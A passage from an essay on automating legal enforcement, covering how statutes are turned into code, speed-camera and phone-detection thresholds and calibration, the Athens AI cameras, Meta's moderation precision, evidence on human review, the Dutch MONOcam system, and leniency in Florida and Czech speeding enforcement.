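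Having a lawyer help translate the rule seems necessary but may not be enough. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) watched 15 teams try to turn a bankruptcy statute into software. Nine consisted only of computer scientists, and six also had legal experts. Even in the mixed teams, the two professions misunderstood each other, and most of the resulting tools gave wrong legal advice and applied standards that were too harsh. The participants did not notice the errors. Bankruptcy law is much more complex than a bus-lane rule, so the error rate may not carry over. The harshness is more worrying for enforcement, because an exception that a team fails to code always counts against the person it was meant to protect. A second lawyer, who had no part in the design, could check the program by working through a few dozen cases by hand and comparing the answers.

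### Checking that the rule is in force

A reported court ruling shows why the first row of the bus-lane table matters. In November 2026, BriefTea's *Court finds A20 40mph limit was invalid, putting 66,000 fines in doubt*, a digest of a GB News report, said that a court had ruled a temporary speed limit on a main road between London and Kent invalid. Some of the fined drivers faced losing their licences or jobs. The digest doesn't name the court or give its reasons, so the earlier disputes about the road are a better guide to what may have gone wrong.

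Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority, cut the speed limit near Sidcup from 70 mph to 40 mph in autumn 2023 because the road was hazardous after rain. In a letter to the London Assembly, the city's elected scrutiny body, the Mayor of London described surface water on the road and a series of incidents after moderate rain, including an overturned vehicle. The 40 mph limit stayed in place until October 2024.

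John Dunlop, one of the drivers prosecuted, fought the case at Bromley magistrates' court. Highways News' *60,000 speeding convictions could be overturned if driver wins TfL case* reports that he argued the temporary signs were smaller than the legal minimum and too low at the roadside for drivers to see, and that the public could not read the order that created the limit. A TfL manager, Gerard O'Toole, agreed in evidence that such an order may criminalise otherwise lawful conduct. But he said TfL had no statutory duty to publish temporary orders and had advertised the change in two local newspapers.

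A motion before the London Assembly in February 2025, *A20 Independent Investigation*, set out further allegations from campaigners, including that the officer named on the order did not appear in the audit record. Weston (2026) reported in *'This could not be simpler'* that after the court's finding became public, campaigners called on the mayor to prove that £6 million in fines had been lawful. The Assembly repeated its call for an independent investigation that same week.

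Checking the cameras would have revealed nothing, because the doubts concerned paperwork and signs. A similar problem had already occurred at the Dover end of the A20, where a judge ruled that ambiguous drafting had made another 40 mph order invalid between June and December 2015. BBC News' *A20 Dover speeding driver fines ruled unlawful* reports that a retired solicitor, Sandra Upton, brought the challenge after being fined, and that more than 1,600 other drivers might have their convictions rescinded. The authority could have found the fault itself by reading its order carefully.

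A court can also strike down a rule because of the authority's reason for making it. In Croydon, south London, the council used cameras to keep through traffic out of some residential streets, with penalties of £160. A High Court judge quashed the orders that made the schemes permanent after concluding that their dominant purpose was to protect enforcement revenue. Highways News' *High Court judge orders end to Croydon's 'unlawful' LTNs* quotes the ruling, which relied partly on the mayor's repeated remarks that the budget had tied his hands. The "purpose" line in a specification therefore has a legal function as well as a practical one, and an authority whose main purpose is revenue should discover this when writing that line, before it buys the cameras.

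A lawyer should check the start and end points, direction of travel, dates, hours and vehicles that the programmers entered against the signed order. Somebody should photograph and measure the signs. The lawyer should repeat the check whenever the order changes or a temporary one runs out. The system should store the order's number with every ticket so that, if a court strikes the order down, the authority can find everyone who paid.

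### Faults in the legal text

A programmer can code a valid law faithfully and still get an absurd result. European lorry drivers must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, and a device called a tachograph records their activity. Joosten and Montoya García, who take most of their examples from European traffic rules, sort such problems into three classes. Some tasks are logically impossible for any computer. Others are simple in principle but would need more time or memory than the visible universe could supply. And some provisions have bizarre mathematical consequences that the drafters probably never noticed.

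The tachograph is an example of the last class. Under the EU's technical rules, it gives each calendar minute a single label. A minute counts as driving if the minutes before and after it both do. Otherwise it takes the label of the longest continuous activity within it.

Suppose a lorry in a slow queue repeatedly moves for 40 seconds and then stands for 80. If each move begins exactly on the minute, the first minute contains 40 seconds of driving and counts as driving. The second contains none, but it also counts because it has a driving minute on either side, so the whole hour is recorded as driving. If the driver joins the queue 20 seconds earlier, each move straddles two minutes. Every minute then contains 20 seconds of driving and 40 unbroken seconds of standing, so none counts as driving. The lorry moves for 20 minutes of the hour in both cases, but the record shows 60 minutes of driving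 in the first and none in the second.

The same provision is circular. If a driver drives for one minute, rests for two and drives for another, the labels "drive, rest, rest, drive" satisfy the rule. So do four labels of "drive", because each of the middle minutes then has driving on both sides. By the same logic, a whole night's rest could count as driving. No inspector would accept that reading, and a programmer can easily avoid it by first labelling every minute by its longest activity and then filling in single-minute gaps. But the programmer has chosen the order of those steps, and a different manufacturer might choose another.

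Under the rules on weekly rest for drivers, a rest period that falls across two weeks may count towards either week, but not both. If that happens every week for a year, there are 2⁵² ways to assign the rests, or about 4.5 quadrillion. A program that tried a million of them each second would take over 140 years to establish that no assignment makes the driver compliant. A better program can work through the year week by week and finish almost at once, but its programmer has to notice the problem first. A simpler program might count each rest in the week where it began, and would then fine drivers who complied under another lawful way of counting.

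Compliance with some rules cannot be judged immediately. A driver who takes a shortened weekly rest has until the end of the third week afterwards to make up the missing hours. A system that issued fines on the day of the short rest would fine some drivers who were going to make up the hours in time.

Joosten and Montoya García recommend formal methods, which use mathematics to prove how a program will behave. Such a proof could have exposed the circular rule, but it could not show whether the variable called "rain" corresponds to a wet road, because it covers only the relation between the symbols and their formal meanings. They also think that software should not exercise discretion. If programmers turn an official's habits into fixed rules, the official no longer considers each case individually, which lawyers call fettering discretion.

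### Language models and vague rules

A language model can apply standards such as "drive with due care" or "no threats" without anyone first writing a formula, which makes it possible to automate such standards. Unlike conventional code, however, the model may give different answers to the same input.

Models may read rules more literally than people do. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested this in *Judge AI* (2025) by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy but not by precedent, while GPT-4o was influenced only by precedent. Prompts intended to make the model behave more like a human judge did not work.

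It is unclear whether the model or the judges did better. A defendant's likeability is legally irrelevant to most appeals, so arguably the model followed the law and the judges did not. Ignoring likeability is an advantage when deciding a parking fine. But the same tendency could be a problem for drivers like Ben, whose defence rests on the purpose of the rule. The experiment did not test that kind of case, and it used a single appeal and a model from 2024. Newer models may behave differently, so an agency would have to run its own trial with its own rule.

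Vague principles also leave a model with something like an official's discretion. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examined datasets in which people or models judge which of two chatbot answers is better or safer according to a list of principles. Principles often conflict or fail to settle the matter, and the person or model judging must then decide which one takes priority. Models trained on such data prioritized the principles differently from the human judges. A content moderation team that gives a model two principles, such as "remove harassment" and "protect political criticism", therefore leaves the model to decide what happens to an abusive post about a minister, and it may decide differently from the staff who wrote the principles.

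*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tried two remedies for ambiguous rules, both borrowed from law. One rewrote the rules until interpreters agreed more often about what they required, much as an agency issues more detailed regulations under a broad statute. The other left the rules unchanged and added instructions on how to interpret them, like the canons that guide judges. In tests on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, both remedies made a panel of interpreters significantly more consistent.

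Consistency is easier to measure than correctness, and a panel can agree on a bad reading. Rewriting a rule may also change what it prohibits. If "no threats" becomes "no statements that mention killing a person", interpreters will agree far more often, but they will also remove "I'll kill you" between friends. The rewriting should therefore be done by the same named people who decide the open choices in a specification. Disagreement among interpreters helps identify those choices. An agency could give the draft rule and a few hundred sample cases to several models and several of its own staff, and see where they disagree. It could then record its decisions on those cases and give them to the model as precedents, provided that it tests on new cases whether they help.

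### Individual directives

The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett have proposed that lawmakers set a goal and machines turn it into "microdirectives", which are instructions for a particular person in a particular situation. A driver might see a limit of 26 mph, calculated for the road, the weather and the car, instead of "drive with due care" or "30 mph". This could combine the flexibility of a standard with the advance notice of a rule. With microdirectives, Montana's drivers would have known the speed limit instead of having to guess what was reasonable.

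Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, call it terrifying that machines could give everyone personal legal instructions. Such a system has to watch everyone all the time. People who receive specific legal commands from an authority may also hold back from lawful speech and action, and Penney's empirical research found such chilling effects. The law would grow without limit, and perhaps nobody could explain how the machine had arrived at any part of it, which would make a directive very hard to challenge in court. Penney and Schneier point to breathalysers, which are far simpler. American courts have found serious flaws in the devices and their software, yet defendants have struggled to get the source code, and the few who succeeded usually did so after years of expensive litigation.

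The surveillance objection is the hardest to answer, because more accurate directives would generally need more data about the person. Opacity depends more on the system's design. If the system records each instruction, a driver can at least prove that the screen showed 26, though not that 26 was a sensible limit. Drivers now take for granted that everyone on the same road is subject to the same limit, and personal limits would remove that protection. When a shared limit is wrong, thousands of people have a reason to complain and one of them may have legal training, whereas each driver would have to discover an error in a personal limit alone. Penney and Schneier would confine such systems to areas like routine government administration, where chilling effects are less likely and fundamental rights are not at stake.

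A motorway sign that adjusts the speed limit to the traffic keeps much of the benefit without tracking drivers, because it gives everyone who passes the same instruction. The camera must still apply the limit the driver saw, and the UK government has had to promise refunds to drivers wrongly caught by England's variable-limit cameras.

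## Handling doubtful cases: thresholds, abstention and human review

A speed camera reading of 45 mph in a 30 mph zone leaves little doubt, but a photograph of a driver with something dark beside her ear could show a phone, a vape or a gloved hand. Even a carefully drafted rule against phones doesn't settle what the picture shows. The system can penalise the driver, or it can abstain, which means making no decision and either dropping the case or passing it to a person.

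### The threshold for a penalty

Suppose a classifier puts the probability that the driver was holding a phone at p. Call the cost of a wrong penalty C_fp and the cost of a missed breach C_fn. If the system penalises her, there is a 1 − p chance that she did nothing wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it drops the case, the expected cost is p × C_fn. A penalty is the better choice only if

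(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a wrong penalty is nine times as bad as a missed breach, the threshold is 0.9. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and that ten-to-one ratio gives a threshold of about 0.91.

Every threshold for issuing fines implies a ratio between the harm of fining an innocent driver and the harm of missing an offence, though nobody can measure these harms precisely and some people will object to weighing them against each other at all. An agency that fines people once the probability of an offence reaches 0.6 is treating a wrong fine as one and a half times as bad as a missed offence, even if nobody there has discussed it. The specification should record this ratio as one of the open choices, with the name of the person who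 chose it.

The confidence threshold for acting should vary with the penalty. A warning letter to the wrong driver does little harm, but a mistaken driving ban may make somebody lose their job, so the same classifier may need a low threshold for letters and a very high one for bans. The harm from missing a violation also varies. A driver who is always on the phone will probably pass the camera again next week, but a platform that misses a real threat of violence may not get another chance to prevent it.

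Besides penalising or dropping a case, the system can pass it to a person. Suppose a missed breach counts as a loss of 1, a wrong penalty as 9 and the reviewer's time as 0.1. If reviewers never made mistakes, they should see every case with a probability of breach between 0.1 and about 0.99. If they wrongly confirm 10% of the false flags they see and wrongly drop 5% of the true ones, that range shrinks to between about 0.54 and 0.98. Below 0.54, the system should drop the case without review, because the losses from reviewers' mistakes and time would outweigh the benefit of catching more breaches. Sending every doubtful case to fallible reviewers can therefore punish more innocent people than necessary, even though it seems cautious.

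### Calibration

The formula works only if p is a real probability. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 turn out to be breaches. Many classifiers rank cases sensibly but aren't calibrated. If only 60% of the cases scored at 0.9 are breaches, every hundred penalties at that score will include 40 innocent people. If a wrongful penalty counts nine times as much as a missed breach, those 40 mistakes weigh 360, while missing the 60 breaches would weigh only 60.

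Training data is a common cause of misleading scores. Developers need many pictures of phones to train a phone detector, so perhaps half of their pictures show one, while on the road only one driver in 200 is holding one. Suppose a picture correctly scores 0.9 on the training mixture, meaning the odds are 9 to 1 that it shows a phone. On the road, the odds before anyone looks at the picture are 1 to 199 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for this picture drop to 9 to 199, a probability of about 4%. Developers can correct for this if they know the base rate, but it varies by road and hour.

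To check calibration, an agency can take a random sample of photographs from each band of scores and have people judge them without seeing the scores. If the sample contains 200 photographs scored at about 0.9, roughly 180 should show phones. The agency should also check night-time photographs and photographs of people in dark clothing separately, since scores can be right on average but far too high at night.

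The threshold applies to each case, but precision is an average, so a system can meet the threshold on average while many of its flags fall short. Suppose half of a system's flags have a 99% chance of being right and the other half have an 81% chance. Its precision is 90%, but half of its flags are below a 90% threshold.

### A million cars a day

Suppose cameras check 1,000,000 cars a day and 0.5% of the drivers are on the phone. The classifier detects 95% of those 5,000 drivers, which gives 4,750 true flags. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 995,000, which gives 4,975 false flags. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 4,750 / 9,725, or 49%, even though the system classifies about 99.5% of all cars correctly.

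If people then review the flags and reject 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones, about 498 false flags and 4,513 true ones remain. Precision rises to 90%, but about 500 innocent drivers still get a fine every day, or some 180,000 a year. If a wrong fine is nine times as bad as a missed breach, the 498 wrong fines do as much harm as about 4,480 missed breaches. That almost cancels out the benefit of catching 4,513 offenders, even before counting the reviewers' pay.

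These figures are invented, but 0.5% is a realistic order of magnitude. Highways England's *Unsafe driver detected every six minutes during UK-first trial* (2022) describes a trial on English motorways and major A-roads in which equipment checked 122,241 vehicles over 64 hours. One detection every six minutes comes to about 640 detections, or 0.5% of the vehicles. The trial counted missing seatbelts as well as phones, so the share for phones alone must have been lower.

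A lower base rate makes the system less precise, even if the software stays the same. If drivers learn about the cameras and phone use falls to 0.1%, true flags drop to 950 while false flags stay at almost 5,000. After the same review, only 64% of the fines would be correct. The agency should raise the threshold to compensate.

A higher threshold may help as much as human reviewers do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it detects 80% of phone users instead of 95% but wrongly flags only 0.05% of other drivers.

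| Setting | Flags a day | Offenders fined | Innocent drivers fined | Share of fines that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no review | 9,725 | 4,750 | 4,975 | 49% |
| Original, with review | 9,725 | 4,513 | 498 | 90% |
| Stricter, no review | 4,498 | 4,000 | 498 | 89% |
| Stricter, with review | 4,498 | 3,800 | 50 | 99% |

Moving from the second row to the last lets about 700 more offenders go, but it spares about 450 innocent drivers and halves the reviewers' workload. That is a very good trade if sparing one innocent driver is worth letting nine offenders go. The last row is probably too optimistic, though, because the false flags that remain at a strict setting involve the objects that look most like phones, and reviewers would reject fewer than 90% of them. A second reviewer may well make the same mistake as the first, such as taking a pen for a phone.

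### The Athens cameras

In May 2026, the newspaper To Vima reported on Greece's pilot of AI traffic cameras. Officers in one Athens traffic unit had reviewed about 5,500 of some 13,000 recorded violations and confirmed only about 400. The classifier had mistaken vapes for phones, drivers scratching their heads for drivers making calls, and an empty seat for a passenger without a seatbelt.

Carscoops' headline, *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts*, goes further than the evidence. According to To Vima, the police caught the empty-seat mistake when they reviewed the footage, which is the purpose of review. To Vima later reported a claim by experts that 90% to 95% of the recorded violations were incorrect. That also overstates the failure rate, because about 3,800 of the rejected cases were speeding cases that relied on a car's average speed between two points. Officials said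 this method had no clear legal basis, but the measurements may have been accurate. Without those cases, officers confirmed 400 of about 1,700, or 24%. That is still poor, and Carscoops cautions that the figures came from a leak.

Official figures followed in July, in the Ministry of Citizen Protection's *Οδική Ασφάλεια* (2026), a presentation on road safety. By 22 July, the police had reviewed 34,292 records from the AI cameras and issued 4,418 fines, or 13%. The ministry also broke down the reasons for 21,073 rejections, a total that seems to include some from a separate set of bus-lane cameras:

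| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| Emergency or state vehicle, or a traffic officer was directing the cars | 38% |
| Vehicle only just over the line | 33% |
| Unclear or night-time picture | 22% |
| Everything else, including misread number plates | 6% |

The largest group consists of specification gaps. The pictures correctly showed an ambulance going through a red light, or a driver following a police officer's instructions, but nobody had coded these exceptions, so reviewers spent their time applying them. A sharper camera would not have helped. The ministry is now considering a register of exempt vehicles and switching cameras off while an officer directs traffic, either of which would spare reviewers thousands of pictures.

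Some mistakes got past them. The ministry's table appears to show that people objected to 28% of the AI cameras' fines and that 28% of those objections succeeded, which would mean that about 8% of all the fines were cancelled. That is not quite an error rate, because some people pay a wrong fine to be rid of it, and Protothema's *More than 2,400 digital traffic fines issued through Greece’s smart camera system* (2026) reports that the police had accepted some earlier objections on health grounds. One driver received an electronic notice for using a phone, with a possible fine of €350 and a 30-day driving ban. According to Interia's *Kamery z AI kontrolują ruch drogowy. Mandat za... drapanie po uchu*, a Polish account based on Greek media, he asked for the photograph, which showed him scratching his ear.

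Enikos' *Τροχαίες παραβάσεις* (2026) quoted ministry officials who put the system's accuracy at about 99%. This could be true if they were counting every passing car, but that figure would be a poor guide to how many fines are correct. According to Enikos, the next step is for the system to confirm violations automatically and send fines straight to drivers' online government inboxes. Based on the July figures, police would have rejected about seven in eight of those unchecked fines if they had reviewed them.

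Automatic confirmation is attractive because human review requires many officers. The ministry estimates that one officer can process up to 48 violations in a shift, even with the new digital forms. At that rate, the roughly 5,000 daily fines in the million-car example would occupy more than 100 officers, and the region has installed another 388 cameras to catch drivers who run red lights. An authority that can't review all its flags can raise the threshold, run fewer cameras, or let flags expire if nobody has looked at them within a few weeks, instead of confirming them automatically.

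### Precision at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, enforces its rules on a far larger scale. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta published its worldwide precision for the first time, reporting that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. It also stated that people had produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter, and that it had removed less than 1% of them in total and less than 0.1% by mistake.

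About one in ten of Meta's removals was wrong, and these mistaken removals made up fewer than one in a thousand of all posts. The two figures describe the same mistakes with different denominators. If Meta removes 900 of 100,000 posts, 90 of them by mistake, the mistakes are 10% of removals and 0.09% of posts. The first percentage is more relevant to someone whose post has been removed. The second is so small mainly because most posts are things like holiday photographs and birthday wishes, which no classifier would flag, and it would shrink further if people posted more of them.

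Meta published no count of wrong removals, but with a ceiling of 0.1%, there could be up to 100 million wrong removals for every 100 billion posts over three months.

Meta set out in January 2025 to allow more speech, and it credits the fall in mistakes to using automation in a more targeted way. The next report, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), states that the rate of mistakes held steady in the last quarter of 2025, except for a "very brief period" when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. Meta did not explain what the bug was or how many posts it affected. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of Instagram removals that were wrong has therefore fallen from as much as 13% to about 8%.

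Over the same period, Meta began to replace its older classifiers with more advanced AI, including large language models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) requires each new system to consistently beat the existing ones in every test, including a comparison with the company's most experienced reviewers, before replacing them. People still write the policies and make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account. In an early test on sexual solicitation, the new AI caught more than twice as many violations as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also credits language models with reducing nudity from about 0.10% to about 0.07% of Facebook views.

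Those results are plausible. A model that understands slang and context should tell a threat from a joke better than an older classifier did, whatever difficulties language models have with vague rules. But Meta measures its own results, and the measurements depend on who labels the samples. When it changed its reviewers' training in 2025, several of its estimates of how much harmful content people saw rose, and Meta attributed most of the rise to the new labelling. It has since also begun to use AI for that kind of measurement. If similar models remove the posts and label the samples, they may make the same mistakes, which would never appear in the figures. Having outsiders label a random sample without seeing the AI's decisions would be a fairly cheap safeguard.

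The 91% average also covers very different rules. Some wrong removals may be acceptable to catch more child abuse material, but probably not to catch more nudity in paintings. If a wrong removal is nine times as bad as a missed violation, enforcing a rule with 91% precision does only slightly more good than harm, and with precision below 90% it does more harm than good. Reporting precision for each rule would show which rules fall below that level.

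### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, YouTube sent reviewers home and let its classifiers take down more videos without a human check. From April to June it removed about 11 million videos, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Users appealed about 320,000 of those removals, and YouTube reinstated around half of the appealed videos, compared with about 25% before. In September it told the *Financial Times* that it was bringing back more human moderators.

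YouTube changed its threshold at the same time, so the difference does not measure the reviewers' contribution alone. It chose to remove too much rather than too little in areas such as child safety and violent extremism, where it thought a missed video would do the most harm. This choice follows from the formula when C_fn is high and nobody is available to review doubtful cases. To limit the damage, YouTube generally did not issue strikes, which can lead to a user losing their channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. It thus set a higher threshold for strikes than for removals, which were easier to reverse.

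Half of the appeals succeeded, but that rate can't be applied to all removals, because only about 3% were appealed and people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The classifiers of 2020 were also much weaker than today's, so the episode is better evidence about thresholds than about what current AI can do unsupervised.

### Evidence on human oversight

Laws often treat human review as the main safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the GDPR does, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green then compared what the policies expect of people with research on what people do.

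People tend to defer to automated systems, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. They fail to act when the system gives no alert, and they follow its advice even when other evidence in front of them contradicts it. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. In Detroit, the police arrested a man because of a match that was clearly wrong.

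People who do overrule an algorithm often make things worse. American judges with access to risk scores regularly detained defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The obvious remedies have also disappointed. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias has persisted despite training and instructions to verify the machine's output. In one American county, however, child welfare staff overrode many of the mistakes of a tool that scored families for risk.

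Green concludes that requirements for human oversight give the public a false sense of security and move the blame from the managers who chose the system to the junior staff who operate it. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before they use it.

How far this applies to cameras is debatable, because much of Green's evidence concerns predictions. A judge cannot check whether a defendant will commit another crime by examining the case more closely, whereas a reviewer can often see whether a driver is holding a phone. The Greek officers rejected 87% of what the AI cameras sent them, and the first human check in Queensland rejected about 95% of the flags, so neither group was simply deferring to the machine. However, the flags in both places were usually wrong, which gave reviewers a strong reason to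 keep checking carefully. That reason weakens as the machine becomes more accurate.

### MONOcam

The Dutch police built a camera system called MONOcam to catch drivers holding phones, an offence with one of the highest traffic fines in the country. An officer sets up the camera on a bridge over a road and sits in a van with a laptop, judging the photographs that the system flags as possible hits. A second officer rechecks every hit the first confirms, and the police issue a fine only if both agree. The designers consulted the data protection authority before collecting any data, and worked out with prosecutors what should count as a hit.

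*Values?* (2024), an ethnography of MONOcam, reports more than 120 hours of observation with 10 of the 11 teams that used it in 2021 and 2022. Almost every officer had some version of the motto "when in doubt, throw it out". In one case, an experienced officer wanted to confirm a hit because of the driver's posture and gaze, although the phone was hard to see. His newer colleague hesitated, and they deleted the photograph.

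The officers were less careful about number plates. An officer called William (all names are pseudonyms) noticed that the software had misread a plate in a case he was already rejecting. He said he usually checked all the plates before closing the program, then realised he hadn't checked any others that day. The rest were correct. "That really makes you lazy", he said, and joked that it was good for the camera to make mistakes sometimes. The phone detector often made mistakes, such as taking windscreen wipers for phones when it rained, so officers watched it closely. The plate reader was almost always right, so William had stopped checking it, even though a misread plate can send the fine to someone who was never there.

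Officers also applied the motto differently. Some were very strict, while others accepted photographs in which the phone could just as well have been a pen. The manual had criteria, such as how many finger sections should be visible, but these left much room for interpretation. Only one "ambassador" per team had received formal training and was supposed to pass it on, and at least two teams replaced their ambassador during the fieldwork without any new training. The second check may have reduced some of these differences, but the second officer saw only pictures a colleague had already confirmed, and some first officers forwarded ambiguous ones because they wanted to discuss them.

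Having a person review the images also gave that person access to them. The laptop showed every passing driver, and one photograph of an innocent driver was shared on WhatsApp because he looked like somebody's colleague. When another driver raised both middle fingers at the camera, an officer rejected the hit, looked up the number plate out of curiosity and fined the owner for having no insurance. A detective rang to ask who had been driving a car that police had linked to a firearms incident. Each of these uses went beyond MONOcam's purpose, and the last two could lead to a penalty or an investigation for something else. Drivers could not see their own photographs online until March 2023. One officer arranged for people to view theirs at a local police station, while another told them to file a formal objection, which could take up to a year.

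These problems don't make MONOcam a failure. One officer with the camera caught 14 drivers in a session, while 22 officers at a roadside check together caught 29. The ethnographer found no sign of severe harm, though this kind of observation can't produce an error rate. The police responded by limiting the display of unflagged drivers' pictures to three seconds, adding a warning against misuse and planning regular sessions for key users. But the design had looked exemplary on paper, and the problems appeared only when someone observed the system in use from inside the van.

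### Designing the review

If telling reviewers to be careful doesn't work, the agency has to change what they see and do. The measures below follow from the evidence on automation bias, but that evidence doesn't show how much each would help people review cases from a traffic camera or a platform. An agency should therefore measure the effect on its own reviewers.

Designers can hide the machine's verdict from reviewers. Instead of "Confirm phone use?", the screen could ask "What is in the driver's hand?", with "nothing" and "can't tell" among the answers. This achieves little if reviewers know that the machine flagged every picture, so the queue has to include some unflagged pictures too. That means more work and more strangers looking at innocent drivers. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second adds less of both. The second reviewer could receive a mix of cases that the first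 confirmed and cases that the first dropped, without being told which is which.

The agency can also plant cases to which it already knows the answer. Airports do this with baggage scanners, whose software inserts images of weapons into pictures of ordinary bags. An enforcement agency mostly needs innocent cases that look like breaches, to measure how often reviewers confirm them. If a reviewer confirms 10 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%, so the agency needs several hundred planted cases to judge one person, or it can pool the results to judge the whole team. Planted cases should include mistakes that the machine rarely makes, such as a misread plate, and exceptions such as a car with a permit. They might have exposed the weakness in New York, where reviewers let the bus cameras' mistakes through. The software must remove every planted case before notices go out.

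A minimum viewing time is simple to add. The "confirm" button could stay inactive for ten seconds while the "drop" button works at once, so that the fastest way to clear a pile of pictures never leads to a fine. For the 9,725 daily flags in the million-car example, ten seconds each adds up to 27 hours of work a day, or about four officers' shifts. But a timer can't make anyone pay attention. Some MONOcam officers watched films in the van, and they could easily keep watching during the ten-second delay. Planted cases would show whether the delay makes any difference.

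Reviewers also need the authority to drop a case without asking a supervisor, and should have no target for how many cases they confirm. Green's evidence is a reason for caution, because discretion lets in bias. Letting reviewers drop cases but never add them removes part of the risk. Under that rule, the officer who looked up the rude driver's insurance could have rejected the hit and done nothing else. Reviewers might still be kinder to some drivers than others. The agency should therefore compare how often each reviewer drops similar cases and discuss the differences using real photographs, as some Dutch teams did on their own initiative.

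Someone senior has to be responsible for the results. If planted cases show that reviewers confirm 10% of false flags, the head of enforcement knows roughly how many innocent people the system will fine next month, and can raise the threshold or hire more staff. Without that number, blame for each wrong fine tends to fall on the officer who clicked "confirm".

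## Building in leniency

Leniency means punishing a clear breach lightly or not at all. A reviewer who drops a doubtful flag isn't being lenient, because the driver may have done nothing wrong. Police officers show leniency at the roadside every day, but somebody has to build it into a camera system.

### Four devices

The simplest form of leniency is a tolerance, a margin beyond the legal limit within which the authority issues no penalty. An authority can also send a warning for a first breach, start penalties low and raise them for repeat breaches, or consider people's excuses case by case.

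| Device | Can a machine apply it? | Cost in deterrence | Cost in fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Yes, from the measurement alone | Drivers who know the margin may use it up | The real limit differs from the posted one |
| Warning for a first breach | Yes, with a record of past warnings | Everyone gets one free breach | A warning sent in error uses up an innocent person's chance |
| Rising penalties | Yes, with a record and a rule for what counts as a repeat | Low early penalties may deter less | Mistakes add up, and people who drive more have more chances to slip |
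| Excuses | No, but it can collect evidence and suspend the fine | Some people will invent excuses | The result depends on the reviewer and on how well the driver argues |

To give warnings or raise penalties for repeat violations, the authority must keep data about people for months. It must also decide whether to tie the record to the driver or the car. If the record is tied to the car, two people who share it could use up each other's warning. Exceptions made by the law, such as one for ambulances, belong in the specification because they aren't leniency.

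### Nine miles an hour over in Florida

Under Florida's speeding law, a driver 1 to 5 mph over the limit gets a warning and no fine. Above that, the fine rises in steps, with a $75 jump at 10 mph over. Many officers add leniency of their own by writing down a lower speed than they saw. In *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, Goncalves and Mello (2025) examined about 1.7 million tickets that 1,960 highway patrol officers wrote between 2007 and 2016. More than a third were for exactly 9 mph over the limit, and fewer than 1% were for 8 or 10. About a quarter of the officers almost never wrote tickets for 9 mph over.

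The officers gained no money either way, because fines go to the county. Goncalves and Mello suspect that the officers wanted to avoid traffic court, where they are expected to appear if a driver contests a ticket. Raising the fine by $125 increased the share of drivers who contested their tickets from 26% to about 37%.

To measure how the discount affects later driving, the two economists compared drivers ticketed by strict officers with drivers ticketed by lenient officers in the same area and shift. A full fine, about $125 higher than a discounted one, cut the chance of another traffic offence within a year by 1.6 percentage points, compared with an overall reoffending rate of about 35%. It also cut the chance of a crash by 0.2 to 0.3 points, although that result is only weakly significant.

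Goncalves and Mello estimate that reoffending would fall by 2.2% if officers stopped giving discounts. That is less than one reoffender per hundred ticketed drivers, which seems a small harm for letting a third of them off part of the fine. About half of the extra reoffending came from the officers' choice of whom to favour. They tended to give full fines to the drivers most likely to reoffend, who hardly responded to them. Among the drivers who got discounts, a full fine would have cut reoffending from 32.5% to about 30.2%. The gap between the two groups' responses is not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. If it is real, it weakens the case for penalties that rise with repetition, because the heaviest fines would go to the people they influence least. One could still argue that repeat offenders deserve such penalties, and Goncalves and Mello do not rule out that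 the officers' notion of fairness was legitimate.

The discounts were also racially unequal. Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, estimate that 42% of officers discriminated when granting them. EconoFact's *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), a summary by the same economists, reports that 34% of white drivers' tickets were at the discounted speed, compared with 25% of minority drivers' tickets. Minority drivers had been going only about 1 mph faster, judging by the tickets of officers who never gave discounts. The least lenient officers also tended to work in counties with many minority drivers. In a simulation, moving lenient officers to those counties closed nearly all of the gap, while removing the 5% of officers who discriminated most made little difference. A camera with the same margin in every county would eliminate both causes of the unequal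 discounts: discrimination by officers and differences in leniency between counties.

### Tickets and fines near Prague

In Říčany, a town just outside Prague, cameras measure each car's average speed over several hundred metres and record every journey, legal or not. Dušek and Traxler (2020) used these records in *Learning from Law Enforcement* to follow more than a million cars for up to four years. The town sends a ticket only if the measured speed is at least 14 km/h above the limit. A little over 3 km/h of that margin is a deduction intended to prevent appeals, and the local police chose the rest. About 13.5% of journeys were over the limit but only 0.3% were over the cutoff, so the tolerance excused roughly 98% of speeding journeys.

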